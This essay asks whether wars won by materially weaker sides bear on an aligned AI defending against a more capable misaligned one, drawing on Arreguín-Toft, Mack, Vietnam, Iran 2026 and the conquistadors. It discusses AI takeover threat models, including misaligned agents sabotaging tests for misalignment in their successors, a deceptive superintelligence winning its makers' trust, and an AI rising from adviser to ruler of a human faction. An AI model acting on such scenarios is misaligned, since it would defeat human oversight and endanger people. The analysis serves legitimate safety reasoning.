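# Do wars between unequal armies tell us anything about contests between unequal minds?

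## The argument from asymmetric wars and what it assumes

In an asymmetric war, one side has many times the other's material power. The stronger side usually wins, but weaker sides have won nearly 30 percent of such wars since 1800, most famously in Vietnam. Some people see this as a hopeful precedent for artificial intelligence (AI). Somebody may build an AI that works against human interests, and it may be more capable than the AIs that people rely on for protection. If badly outgunned armies could hold off a superpower, the protective AIs might be able to hold off a more capable AI.

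Both sides in those wars were human, however. One side had fewer soldiers and worse weapons, but its commanders could think about as well as the enemy's. It is much less clear what we can learn from their success about a contest in which one side thinks better.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Materially weaker sides have often won wars against much stronger opponents.
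2. An aligned AI that lags behind a misaligned AI is the weaker side in a contest between them.
3. So an aligned AI can lag behind a misaligned one and still survive.

People seldom write out the whole argument like this, and its parts come from literatures that rarely overlap. Political scientists have worked on the first step for half a century. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack (1975) asked why industrial powers had failed against nationalist movements in Indochina, Algeria and elsewhere, but he was not writing about machines. Commentary on military technology also includes this step. In *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity*, Feffer cites the Vietnamese under American bombing, Iraqi insurgents with roadside bombs and the Taliban, who waited, as opponents who beat far more advanced weaponry. The second and third steps appear mostly on internet forums, where people argue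 over how far behind a protective AI could be and still be effective, usually without mentioning any war. Game theorists have also modelled what a side with fewer resources can still achieve. The combined argument may therefore be cruder than what any one person believes.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on companies that delegate their AI research to AI systems, defines alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Neither definition depends on how capable the AI is, so an aligned AI may be a better or worse thinker than a misaligned one. As of November 2026, no company had a clear method for training models that reliably do what their developers intend.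 *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also describes how a misaligned AI could gain an advantage. If misaligned agents do much of a company's research, they could sabotage the tests meant to expose misalignment in their successors, and the company could then put those successors in charge of the next round of research.

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in a 2014 book, along with "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world against all opposition. Whether a lead is large enough depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A superintelligence would not automatically have such a lead. *The Manhattan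 Trap* (2025), which deals with rivalry between states, argues that a technology gives a decisive military advantage only if it brings a very rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and undermines existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. If the technology spread gradually, as industrial machinery did, other states could keep rough parity.

### Two meanings of "weaker"

The first premise is about material inferiority, meaning fewer soldiers, weapons, money or computers. The 30 percent figure comes from *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001). Arreguín-Toft multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the product for the stronger side because strong states have commitments elsewhere. He called a war asymmetric if the resulting ratio was at least 5 to 1. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million under arms,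 while North Vietnam had about 19 million and 256,000. After halving the American product, the ratio was roughly 49 to 1.

This ratio doesn't measure thinking. Arreguín-Toft knew that it left a lot out, and in the later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, defended using material power because researchers can count and compare it, unlike luck or leadership. This is a reasonable choice for a study of wars, because planners in Hanoi and Washington had the same kind of brain, even though they differed in experience and judgement.

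The second premise is about cognitive inferiority. An AI with a capability lag of six months is as good as the best AI was six months ago. It may run on just as many computers as its opponent, but it sees fewer options, forecasts worse or plans more slowly. To get from the first premise to the conclusion, we must also assume that whatever let materially weaker sides win would help a side that thinks less well, and almost all of the dispute is about this assumption.

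A card player can be weak in either sense, by holding a bad hand or by playing badly. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which misaligned AIs take over the world. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that people could defend themselves better than the scenario allows. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), considered a deceptive superintelligence that had already won the trust of its makers and of the US government. He judged that it would be "the superior player" and would also have "the better hand of cards". Asymmetric wars are evidence about players with bad hands, and extending that evidence to bad players requires a further argument.

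### Speed, knowledge and quality of thought

A side can think less well than its opponent in more than one way, and the remedies differ.

One side may be slower than the other. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The gap could be enormous. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, puts the components of digital minds at ten million times the speed of neurons. The slower side could find and understand the same plans, but too late to use them. More time would solve this, so a speed gap should hurt the slower side least where the contest itself is slow, for instance where both sides have to wait for factories.

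A gap in knowledge is different, because the weaker side would understand the stronger side's discovery at once if somebody explained it. The discovery might be a flaw in some widely used software or a new technique in biology. The weaker side can close this gap by spying or by making the discovery itself. Two AIs built a few months apart by similar methods might differ largely in this way, though nobody can assume that.

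Minds can also differ in quality of thought. *Superintelligence 5* describes a quality superintelligence as one that can carry out intellectual tasks humans can't manage in practice, even if it is no better or faster at the things humans can do. Bostrom compares this to the difference between humans and other animals. The gap is qualitative when the weaker side could not find or follow the stronger side's plans even with more time. For example, a chimpanzee would not work out what a rifle factory was for, even if it studied the factory for a century.

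Bostrom's own list includes collective superintelligence rather than knowledge. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves with more members or better organisation. Every extra copy of an AI needs computers to run on, so having more copies is better treated as a material advantage, and only better organisation as a cognitive one.

These gaps may not stay separate for long. Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A mind that is only faster can use some of its extra time to research how to build a better mind. Anyone who expects a defender AI (an aligned AI that protects people against a misaligned one) to cope with a small speed gap is therefore also assuming that the contest ends before the faster side builds a better mind.

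### Where the cases fall

Opponents can have equal or unequal resources and equal or unequal minds. The cases people cite in this debate fall into these four combinations roughly as follows.

| | Minds equal | Minds unequal |
|---|---|---|
| **Resources equal** | Game models with matched players, as a baseline | Strategies that one side cannot see or copy; AI players of unequal ability who start from the same position |
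| **Resources unequal** | Wars between strong and weak states since 1800; the 1991 Gulf War; the Spanish conquests, with a gap in knowledge; game models in which one side has fewer troops | Humans and other animals; chess with a missing queen; a defender AI a few months behind, if it also has fewer computers |

The wars sit in the lower left. The contest that people worry about is somewhere on the right, and its exact place depends on what each side has. In the lower right, the better mind may start with less, like a grandmaster playing without a queen, or with more, as in Kokotajlo's scenario. When people argue about "a smarter AI", each side often has a different one of these two situations in mind.

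### Causes and transfer

Weak sides that won wars did so because particular things helped them, not because they were weak. A finding about wars applies to AI only if those things would still help a side with the inferior mind.

Some of them lay in the stronger side's politics. Mack observed that the great powers never came close to full mobilisation in these wars. At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, American troops there made up less than a quarter of one percent of the country's population, and opposition at home kept the number down. A misaligned AI has no electorate, though it might have other reasons to hold back, such as a need to stay hidden or better uses for its computers. One would have to argue for each separately.

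The weaker side may also count on its enemy's restraint. When the British took the Boer capital of Bloemfontein in March 1900, the surviving Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. According to Arreguín-Toft, their faith in British civility tipped the balance towards a guerrilla war. The British went on to put civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died. The Boers had risked their families' lives because they expected the British to have scruples, and an AI that is misaligned in the relevant sense may have none.

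Sanctuary looks more promising, because a forest hides a fighter from a clever pursuer as well as from a numerous one. But the pursuer may think of cutting down the forest, as the Russians did in Chechnya in the nineteenth century.

The weaker side's own thinking is the cause that bears most directly on the question. Arreguín-Toft argues that every strategy has an ideal counterstrategy, and that a side that can predict its opponent's strategy gains a great deal by choosing that strategy's counter. North Vietnam did something like this after losing a series of pitched battles. Its leaders studied the engagements and concluded that American manoeuvre and firepower would destroy their regular units in almost any open fight. Their troops began fighting so close to the enemy that the Americans could not call in aircraft or artillery, and Hanoi moved resources into the guerrilla war. All of this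 took analysis, prediction and invention, and a cognitively inferior side has less of these abilities.

### Three possible answers

Some people think the evidence transfers, usually because they hold that thinking can only do so much against a bad position. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argues that even an intellect beyond all human ability could not overcome a missing queen in chess, and adds that experts can follow most of the moves of AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* goes further, arguing that as strategy games become more complex, small errors grow, prediction gets harder, and numbers and position count for more relative to intelligence. Both arguments have some force, but the size of the gap in skill also matters, since a beginner can easily lose to a grandmaster who has no queen.

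They are also hard to reconcile with the wars. People cite the missing queen to show that resources decide contests, but Vietnam shows that they often don't. Anyone who appeals to both has to explain why resources would protect people from a cleverer AI when they did not protect the United States from North Vietnam.

A second answer is that these wars are not evidence either way. The opposing sides had roughly equal minds, so the wars cannot show what a difference in minds does. On this view, the record should not change one's estimate of a lagging AI's chances.

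The third, gloomier answer is that the evidence counts against the weaker mind. If weak sides won partly by using their intelligence to offset the enemy's strength, then a side that thinks less well than its enemy lacks one of the main tools behind those victories. A new misaligned AI would also probably begin with far fewer resources than the rest of the world, so the history of materially weaker sides beating stronger ones is a precedent for the AI. When BBC Science Focus raised the prospect of an AI at war with humanity, the defence analyst Paul Scharre took the gloomy side and asked whether chimpanzees could win a war against humans.

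The answers may differ by cause and by gap. Sanctuary might carry over to contests between minds even if restraint does not, and tricks that work for a defender only slightly slower than its opponent might be useless across a qualitative gap.

### Winning and surviving

The argument's first premise is about winning, while its conclusion is about survival. This matters less than it might seem, because many of the weak side's victories were a kind of survival. The insurgents in Mack's cases could not invade their opponents' homelands and did not defeat them militarily, but they lasted until the other side lost the political ability to go on. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's 1969 remark that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." Arreguín-Toft likewise counts stalemates and wars still in progress as losses for the strong side.

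So far this helps the argument, since the defender AI only has to avoid defeat. But the great powers could withdraw. France survived losing Algeria, and the war ended because France had less to lose by leaving than by staying. A misaligned AI that needs control of the world for its purposes could not withdraw in this way, so a defender would have to outlast it indefinitely or find some way to disarm it.

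It also matters who survives. Arreguín-Toft notes that guerrillas leave their farms, families and towns in the enemy's hands, a sacrifice that becomes too great when the enemy aims to destroy the people. A defender AI could keep running on a few hidden servers long after the people it was built to protect were dead. Stopping the other AI from ever gaining a decisive strategic advantage would not be enough to protect people either, because destroying a society can take much less power than ruling it.

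## Wars between strong and weak states since 1800

The figure of nearly 30 percent comes from a list of 197 wars that Arreguín-Toft compiled, mostly from the Correlates of War project, a database of conflicts since the early nineteenth century. He left out conflicts that averaged fewer than 1,000 battle deaths a year and wars in which the two sides became much more equal before the end. The half-century breakdown in his 2005 book shows that weak sides have done better over time.

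| Period | Asymmetric wars | Share the weak side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

Some of the weak sides that won had fewer people than their opponents but better weapons or better-run armies. Arreguín-Toft records the Second Opium War (1856–60) as a loss for the strong side. Britain and France won that war, so the strong side must have been China, because population counts for so much in the measure. By the same reasoning, Japan was the weak side when it beat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and so was Israel in the Six-Day War of 1967. The 30 percent therefore includes victories like Britain's over China, which people don't have in mind when they take hope from the record of weak sides.

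### Direct and indirect strategies

Arreguín-Toft explains the weak side's victories by how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy targets the enemy's capacity to fight, and an indirect one targets the enemy's will. He assumes the strong side attacks and the weak side defends, and each can choose a direct or an indirect strategy.

The attacker's direct option is to send its forces to destroy the defender's army or seize its cities. Its indirect option is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, chiefly by harming civilians. He counts some strategic bombing as barbarism. The defender's direct option is to block the attack with its army, and its indirect option is to fight a guerrilla war. Guerrillas avoid pitched battles and wear the enemy down through lost soldiers, supplies and above all time. They need somewhere to hide and a population willing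 to give them food and information.

If both sides choose the same approach, the weak side should lose quickly because nothing protects it from the enemy's greater power. When they choose opposite approaches, the strong side cannot use its power effectively. A conventional army cannot destroy guerrillas who refuse to meet it, and bombing a population that is defending itself tends to make it more determined to resist, as German bombing did in London. The war goes on longer, and people in the stronger country, who expected a quick victory, begin to turn against it.

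| Approaches | Wars | Strong side won | Weak side won | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 151 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 2.69 years |
| Opposite | 22 | 36.4% | 63.6% | 4.86 years |

Opposite approaches also became more common, rising from 5.9 percent of asymmetric wars before 1850 to 22.2 percent after 1950. Arreguín-Toft puts this down to imitation. After the Second World War, the industrial powers trained for fast armoured warfare in Europe, while rebels in Algeria, Cuba, Malaya and elsewhere copied the long guerrilla war that had brought Mao Zedong to power in China. When industrial powers fought such rebels, the two sides therefore used opposite approaches.

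More than two-thirds of the weak sides' victories came in same-approach wars, which the theory predicts they would lose. They won about 35 of those 151 wars, and 14 of the 22 opposite-approach wars. Adrien Schu, who reviewed Arreguín-Toft's book in French, pointed out that the share of same-approach wars won by weak sides rose from 7 percent in 1800–1849 to 32 percent after 1950. Something other than a mismatch of strategies must therefore have been helping them. Better weapons are one possible reason. Mark Souva mentions in his 2007 review of Arreguín-Toft that arms makers in Britain, France, Germany and Austria sold their products all over the world, even to countries that their own governments disliked. If such weapons helped, some weak sides were less weak than their numbers suggest, and we can learn less from their victories about overcoming a large disadvantage.

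### Unequal stakes

Mack argued that strong states can lose to weak ones because the two sides have different amounts at stake. The war is total for insurgents under occupation, because defeat threatens everything they have, but limited for the occupying power, because the insurgents cannot invade its homeland. The occupying power therefore has to weigh the war against other demands on its money and political attention, and as its losses and spending rise, more people at home question the war.

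France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000. By 1954 it had sent nearly 200,000 men, and it gave up after a defeat at Dien Bien Phu that involved just 3 percent of them. Sending more troops had made things worse in one respect, since every increase added to the strain at home. But a smaller force would have been easy to attack if it spread out enough to control the countryside, and would have left the countryside to the guerrillas if it stayed together.

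Mack insisted that this process results from the structure of the conflict, not from bad generalship. If he was right, that is good news for a defender AI, because a brilliant general would face the same problem as a mediocre one. But the process depends on the strong side being able to tolerate defeat, and Mack recognised that his explanation fails when it cannot. The Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 because it thought its security and its hold on eastern Europe were at stake. Mack also expected white settlers who broke away from the mother country, as they had in Rhodesia, to be a more formidable enemy than the empire had been, because they would be fighting for their own survival with almost nothing to restrain them.

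An AI seeking full control would be more like the settlers than like France. Settler regimes had high stakes but could still lose, as they did when majority rule came to Rhodesia in 1980 and to South Africa in 1994. In both cases, though, the rulers accepted a settlement that let them stay in the country. An opponent that needs complete control could not accept a compromise of that kind.

Mack's explanation might still apply to part of a contest with such an AI. Even an opponent with unlimited ambitions has limited resources at any moment, and it might put off attacking a well-defended target it didn't yet need. This would give the defender time, but the opponent could attack later, when it was stronger.

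The explanation has other gaps. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital. Before the Boer War, Britain reasoned that its empire depended on India and that India depended on the sea route past the Cape, so it had to resist the independence of two small inland republics. He adds that unequal stakes cannot explain why weak sides win more often now than in 1850, when the stakes were just as unequal. Unequal stakes also take time to have an effect, because a public cannot tire of a war that ends in two weeks. The weak side must first survive the opening of the war, and Mack assumed that the insurgents had.

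### Vietnam, 1965–73

The American war in Vietnam consisted of several contests at once, and the two sides did not win the same ones.

In March 1965 the United States began a bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, to make North Vietnam stop supporting the guerrillas in the South. Hanoi defended itself with fighter aircraft and a growing network of radar and missiles. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, received reports that the military value of the destroyed targets was zero. Air Force leaders, who believed in strategic bombing, blamed the poor results on how the campaign was being carried out. The bombing continued until November 1968.

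American troops destroyed North Vietnamese regular units in one battle after another, which pushed Hanoi towards guerrilla war. The same troops did badly against guerrillas. They relied on artillery and air strikes that killed many civilians, and gradually alienated the villagers whose help they needed. The Marines had more success by stationing small platoons in villages alongside local fighters and patrolling outwards until the secured areas met. But this was slow, and the Americans were short of time.

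They then attacked the guerrillas' base of support. The Strategic Hamlets programme moved villagers into fortified settlements, but corrupt officials stole the supplies and many villagers went over to the guerrillas. The Phoenix programme, which used intelligence to find and kill guerrilla leaders, was much more effective. Nguyen Co Thach, later Vietnam's foreign minister, admitted that it "wiped out many of our bases" in the South.

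By 1969, according to Arreguín-Toft, the United States had defeated North Vietnam militarily. Hanoi pulled back some of its troops, reduced the fighting and waited for American opinion to force a withdrawal, which came in 1973. Schu thought this undermined Arreguín-Toft's theory, because the United States had found the right counterstrategy and still lost. The result seems to have depended on which side was willing to keep fighting, which is closer to Mack's account.

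### Analysis: could a better thinker have beaten Hanoi?

None of these writers asked how Hanoi would have fared against a cleverer enemy, so the answers here are analysis rather than findings. Suppose the opponent had the same troops, aircraft, money and voters as the United States, but much better judgement. Four things helped Hanoi win, and such an opponent would have been better able to remove some of them than others.

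A more intelligent enemy could not have done much to reduce North Vietnam's tolerance of losses. American planners assumed that beyond some number of deaths the North would stop supporting the war in the South, but by 1967 McNamara had concluded that reaching this point would mean virtual genocide. Nationalism and anger at the bombing kept the North Vietnamese going. A more intelligent enemy would have foreseen that bombing would feed the anger, and would have used the aircraft for something else. But unless it was extraordinarily persuasive, it could not have made the North Vietnamese care less about their country. Their tolerance of losses protected them only against an enemy unwilling to commit genocide, and that unwillingness depends on the enemy's aims rather than its intelligence.

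Sanctuary is harder to judge. Forests and border trails hid the guerrillas, and Cambodia sheltered units that the Phoenix programme had driven out. Finding hidden people is largely a problem of information, and a better analyst would probably have located more of them using the same informers and photographs. North Vietnam was a different kind of sanctuary, because American leaders limited the war for fear that China would intervene and a world war might follow. If they were wrong about China, a better forecaster could have taken risks that they refused, but if they were right, no amount of cleverness would have made an invasion safe.

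Hanoi got much of its weaponry from the Soviet Union and China, which were bitter rivals by the late 1960s. President Nixon tried to exploit the rivalry in 1972 by courting both governments, and a better diplomat might have tried it years earlier. But the two powers were also competing for influence in Hanoi, which gave each a reason to keep sending arms. A better diplomat with the same leverage could perhaps have reduced the flow, but probably not stopped it. Weak sides don't always need outside support. In Arreguín-Toft's data, those without any were still three times as likely to win when the two sides used opposite strategic approaches as when they used the same one.

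Misjudgement is the cause of the American defeat that a better thinker would most obviously have removed. Political and military leaders told the public to expect a quick victory. Just before the Tet offensive of 1968, the American commander, William Westmoreland, declared that "the enemy's hopes are bankrupt." The army had trained for a land war in Europe, and successive governments assumed that Hanoi would make concessions once it had lost on the battlefield. A wiser government could have prepared the public for a long war and trained more troops to fight guerrillas, as Arreguín-Toft recommends. But if Mack was right that the structure of the conflict decided its outcome, better decisions would have made the war longer or reduced its losses without changing the result.

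A very good strategist might also have kept the United States out of the Vietnam War in 1965, and Hanoi would then have won sooner. Better thinking can lead a strong side with little at stake to leave a weak opponent alone, but it gives the weak side no such protection if the strong side wants everything.

### The reversal argument

The gloomier reading of asymmetric wars is that they show the value of thinking and so count against a lagging AI. The strength of this reversal argument depends first on how much strategy mattered. Arreguín-Toft himself concludes that material power alone explains a majority of outcomes since 1800. Strong sides won about 72 percent of the 173 wars in which he could identify both strategies. We can use his figures to estimate what a side might gain from better prediction, on the generous assumption that the choice of strategy caused the difference in win rates.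 If the strong sides had always foreseen the weak side's approach and matched it, they would have won 77 percent of the wars, only slightly more than they did. If the weak sides had always chosen the opposite approach, their share would have risen from 28 percent to 64 percent.

On these figures, good prediction greatly helps a side with fewer resources but adds little for a side that already has far more. People and their defender AIs would be the strong side, in Arreguín-Toft's sense, against a new misaligned AI with few resources, but a cleverer opponent could choose an approach that made their advantage useless. The estimate may be too low, since it gives each side only two options and a much better mind might find others.

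It is less clear that weak sides owed their strategies to superior thinking. Many of them copied Mao, and copying a strategy takes less ability than inventing one. A lagging AI could likewise adopt any defence that somebody else had worked out, but it could not count on surprise, because its opponent could study the same defence. Copying worked for rebels because the industrial powers had built their equipment and training around a different kind of war and were slow to adapt. Schu asked why the strong sides in Arreguín-Toft's account do not learn from one another as the weak ones do; a better-thinking opponent presumably would.

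North Vietnam also benefited from its organisation. It had two forces, one trained for conventional war and the other for guerrilla war, so it could change its approach more quickly than the United States could. Its generals may have been no cleverer than the Americans. Arreguín-Toft's data do not compare better minds with worse ones, so anyone making the reversal argument has to infer the value of thinking from the value of choosing a good strategy.

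Even so, the reversed argument depends on weaker assumptions than the original, which holds only if the causes of weak-side victories would still operate when one side thinks much better than the other. For the reversal, it is enough that prediction and invention were among those causes, as they plainly were in Vietnam. The reversal gives a reason to expect a weaker mind to do worse than the weak armies did, although it doesn't show how much worse.

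### Soldiers and steel as predictors

Another weakness of the original argument is that material resources may not usually decide the outcome of a war. If they don't, surviving a large deficit in them is not impressive.

In the 2004 book *Military Power*, the analyst Stephen Biddle complained that theories of victory rested on weak evidence. He sorted them into theories about numbers, technology and force employment, meaning how an army uses what it has (The Dupuy Institute, 2016, *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?*). Biddle put most weight on force employment. Since the First World War, successful armies have relied on cover, concealment, dispersion and close coordination between small units and different kinds of weapons. An army that cannot do these things loses its soldiers to modern firepower before their numbers can make a difference.

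Statistical work also suggests that resources are a poor predictor of who will win. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reported that material resources predicted victory in battle no better than a coin toss. It also described a study of 381 battles since 1900, in which the political scientist Michael Beckley found that income per capita was the best single predictor. Kenkel and Carroll, in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the capability ratio, the standard measure of relative military power, on disputes between states. They found it "barely better than random guessing" and used machine learning to build a better measure.

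The coin-toss result cannot apply to very unequal wars, since strong sides won about 72 percent of those in Arreguín-Toft's study. The statistical studies include many opponents of similar size, where a small difference in resources would not be expected to decide much. Being outnumbered five to one is a real handicap, but a much smaller one than the ratio suggests. To the extent that these measures of resources predict winners poorly, North Vietnam's survival at a disadvantage of about 50 to 1 is less remarkable than it sounds, and it tells us little about disadvantages that matter more.

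The poor record of material measures weakens the first premise of the argument from asymmetric wars, but it does not show that intelligence is the missing factor or that inferior thinking is a bigger handicap. Force employment, or how an army uses its troops and weapons, is closer to thinking than a headcount is, and armies that are bad at it can suffer terribly, as Iraq's did in the 1991 Gulf War. But it also depends on training, trust and politics. A dictator may understand why junior officers should act on their own initiative and still forbid it for fear of a coup. Income per capita is even harder to interpret, because rich countries have better schools but also better equipment and maintenance.

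### Problems with the data

Both the original argument and its reversal rely on a list of wars that states chose to fight. A weak state that expects to lose often gives in to a threat, so there is no war to count. The weak states that fought probably had some reason for confidence, such as mountainous terrain or a powerful ally. The list also requires a minimum number of battle deaths, which excludes conquests that met little resistance, and Mack notes that in the colonial era industrial powers usually crushed resistance with "speedy efficiency". Both effects make weak sides look more successful than they would in a random sample of unequal contests.

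Selection can also keep some weak-side victories off the list, because strong states should avoid wars they expect to lose. They don't seem to be very good at this. Lindley and Schildkraut found that states won more than 70 percent of the wars they started before 1900, but only about a third of those they started since 1945. If states start wars expecting to win, many have been badly mistaken. A better forecaster would start fewer losing wars, so weak sides would win a smaller share of the wars it started, even if it fought no better.

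The coding of strategies is a bigger problem. Arreguín-Toft classified each side's approach knowing who had won, and the result of a bombing campaign can affect how it is classified. He counted strategic bombing as barbarism, a form of indirect attack, if the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after damage assessments had cast considerable doubt on whether the campaign was working. A failing campaign is therefore more likely to count as indirect. Against a conventional defence, an indirect attack is an opposite approach, so the theory predicts that the attacker will lose.

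He classifies Vietnam inconsistently, as an opposite-approach war in a note to the 2001 article but as a same-approach war in the list of cases at the end, along with the French war in Indochina, the Algerian war and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Counting Vietnam as opposite-approach would change the weak side's record in those wars from 14 wins out of 22 to 15 out of 23, which would barely affect the overall result. It is still odd that some of the best-known guerrilla victories of the twentieth century are exceptions to a theory about why guerrillas win.

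Souva raised a deeper problem in his review of Arreguín-Toft. Leaders choose strategies to suit their terrain, technology and political system. Mountains make guerrilla war possible and also make a country hard to conquer, so a comparison of strategies may attribute some of the mountains' effect to guerrilla war. This problem also affects the reversal argument, because a victory due to terrain is not evidence for the value of thinking. Arreguín-Toft accepts that his data can establish only a correlation, and he relies on case studies to argue for a cause.

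### The 2026 war with Iran

In the American and Israeli war with Iran, which began around the start of March 2026, the better-armed side also had AI tools. Both attackers had already used AI for several years to sort intelligence and suggest targets.

They opened with strikes on Iran's leadership. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) explains that Iran had prepared for this since 2005 with what its planners called a mosaic defence, a decentralised command structure meant to keep working after the leaders were dead. Iran's foreign minister said that the country had spent two decades studying American defeats in neighbouring countries. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital global shipping route. Its aim was to survive long enough to make the war too expensive for its enemies.

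The attackers had not planned properly for the closure. For decades, American officers had regarded Hormuz as the key risk of a war with Iran, but two officials familiar with the early planning said the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close it. The officials thought ships stationed there from the outset could probably have prevented the closure. The United States had the ships and knew the risk, but failed to act on it. AI that finds targets faster would not have corrected that mistake, because somebody still had to ask whether destroying the targets would end the war.

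In June the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum that declared the war over and the strait open but left the future of Iran's nuclear programme for later talks (Reuters, *Explainer-Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?*, 2026). An Iranian deputy foreign minister claimed "great victories" (Arab News, *Iranian officials portray peace deal as strategic victory over US and Israel*, 2026). Shuker and Milburn largely agreed, and described Iran as dictating the terms of the peace. Hussain's *No victory, no defeat* (2026) was more doubtful, citing thousands dead and an agreement that many analysts expected to collapse. By mid-July fighting had resumed. In August the memorandum's 60-day deadline passed without a deal, but the two sides had reportedly agreed to an extension (The Jerusalem Post, *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires*). It is too early to count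 the war as a victory for the weak side, although even a stalemate would count as one under Arreguín-Toft's rules.

The two main parts of Iran's strategy have different implications for a defender AI. The threat to Hormuz worked because the attackers neglected a danger they knew about, and a better-thinking opponent with the same navy would probably have guarded against it. The mosaic defence relied much less on the enemy's mistakes. Iran set it up in peacetime, and local commanders could keep fighting without outguessing American or Israeli planners. A weaker mind could prepare something similar, as long as it correctly foresaw the kind of attack it would face.

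## Lopsided victories: the Spanish conquests and the 1991 Gulf War

Unlike Iran's leaders, the rulers of Mexico and Peru in the early sixteenth century had little idea what kind of attack was coming. Small bands of Spaniards, with many local allies, overthrew them within a few years. In 1991 an American-led coalition routed a large Iraqi army in a ground war of about 100 hours. Writers on AI cite these episodes against the hopeful reading of asymmetric wars, arguing that a side that is only somewhat ahead can win overwhelmingly.

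The Spaniards were the weak side in both people and soldiers, although Arreguín-Toft's list starts too late to include their conquests. In the analogy, they stand for a new misaligned AI with few resources, and the empires they attacked stand for humanity.

### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and destroyed his ships so that nobody could retreat. He wanted to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Its rulers, the Mexica, lived in Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000. Cortés fought some local peoples on the way inland and allied with others who resented Aztec rule, so his force grew even as he lost Spaniards.

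The emperor, Moctezuma, received Cortés warily. Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and governed through him. A Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's own then arrived on the coast to arrest him because his expedition was illegal. He left 200 men in the capital, surprised and defeated the newcomers, and took the survivors into his army. While he was away, the men he had left behind massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned and was besieged with them. Moctezuma died, and on the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out, losing roughly 800 to 1,200 men and about 4,000 allies from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state hostile to the Aztecs.

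The expedition would probably have ended there if Tlaxcala had not sheltered the survivors. Cortés and the Tlaxcalans organised a general uprising, while smallpox killed people on both sides across the region. In May 1521, Cortés began the final assault on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so only about one attacker in a hundred was Spanish. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats, and the city held out for eleven weeks. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

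Francisco Pizarro reached the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had killed the previous emperor, and his son Atahualpa had just defeated a brother in the civil war that followed. Pizarro got a meeting with Atahualpa by promising that he came in peace, then ambushed his largely unarmed retinue and took him prisoner. The Spaniards gave orders through him for months, then killed him, allied with some of the Inca generals and occupied the capital, Cuzco.

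The Spaniards next ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped and rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and his followers drifted away. The Spaniards then fought a civil war among themselves. They did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used these stories to argue against a view he had heard from other people who study AI, that nobody can take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined. The conquistadors had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, knew very little about the places they invaded, and were betraying one another.

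Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors' technology was better than their opponents', but not by an overwhelming margin. Men in steel armour could still die, and gunpowder was scarce. To show that equipment can't fully explain the conquests, he imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. Kokotajlo doubts that the warriors would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

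He guesses that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning. The conquistadors judged well whom to ally with and which promises they could break. He attributes this to experience rather than talent, because Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow.

If this is right, a misaligned AI about as far ahead of its opponents as Cortés was of his might win with better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and persuasion. It would not need swarms of self-replicating nanobots. It could also begin as the adviser to a human faction and end up ruling it. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, called the cases suggestive rather than proof.

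His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who in 1506 helped the Portuguese king plan the seizure of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, then the centre of world trade. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. By Kokotajlo's account, he had carried out the plan by 1513, with crucial help from local allies and none from plague or civil war. But taking ports requires much less than ruling an empire. The Portuguese also had a large lead at sea, where no locally built ship could match their warships. Albuquerque chose targets that ships could reach, where the Portuguese advantage was greatest, so his success is weak evidence of what a small lead can do.

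### Disease, allies and disarray

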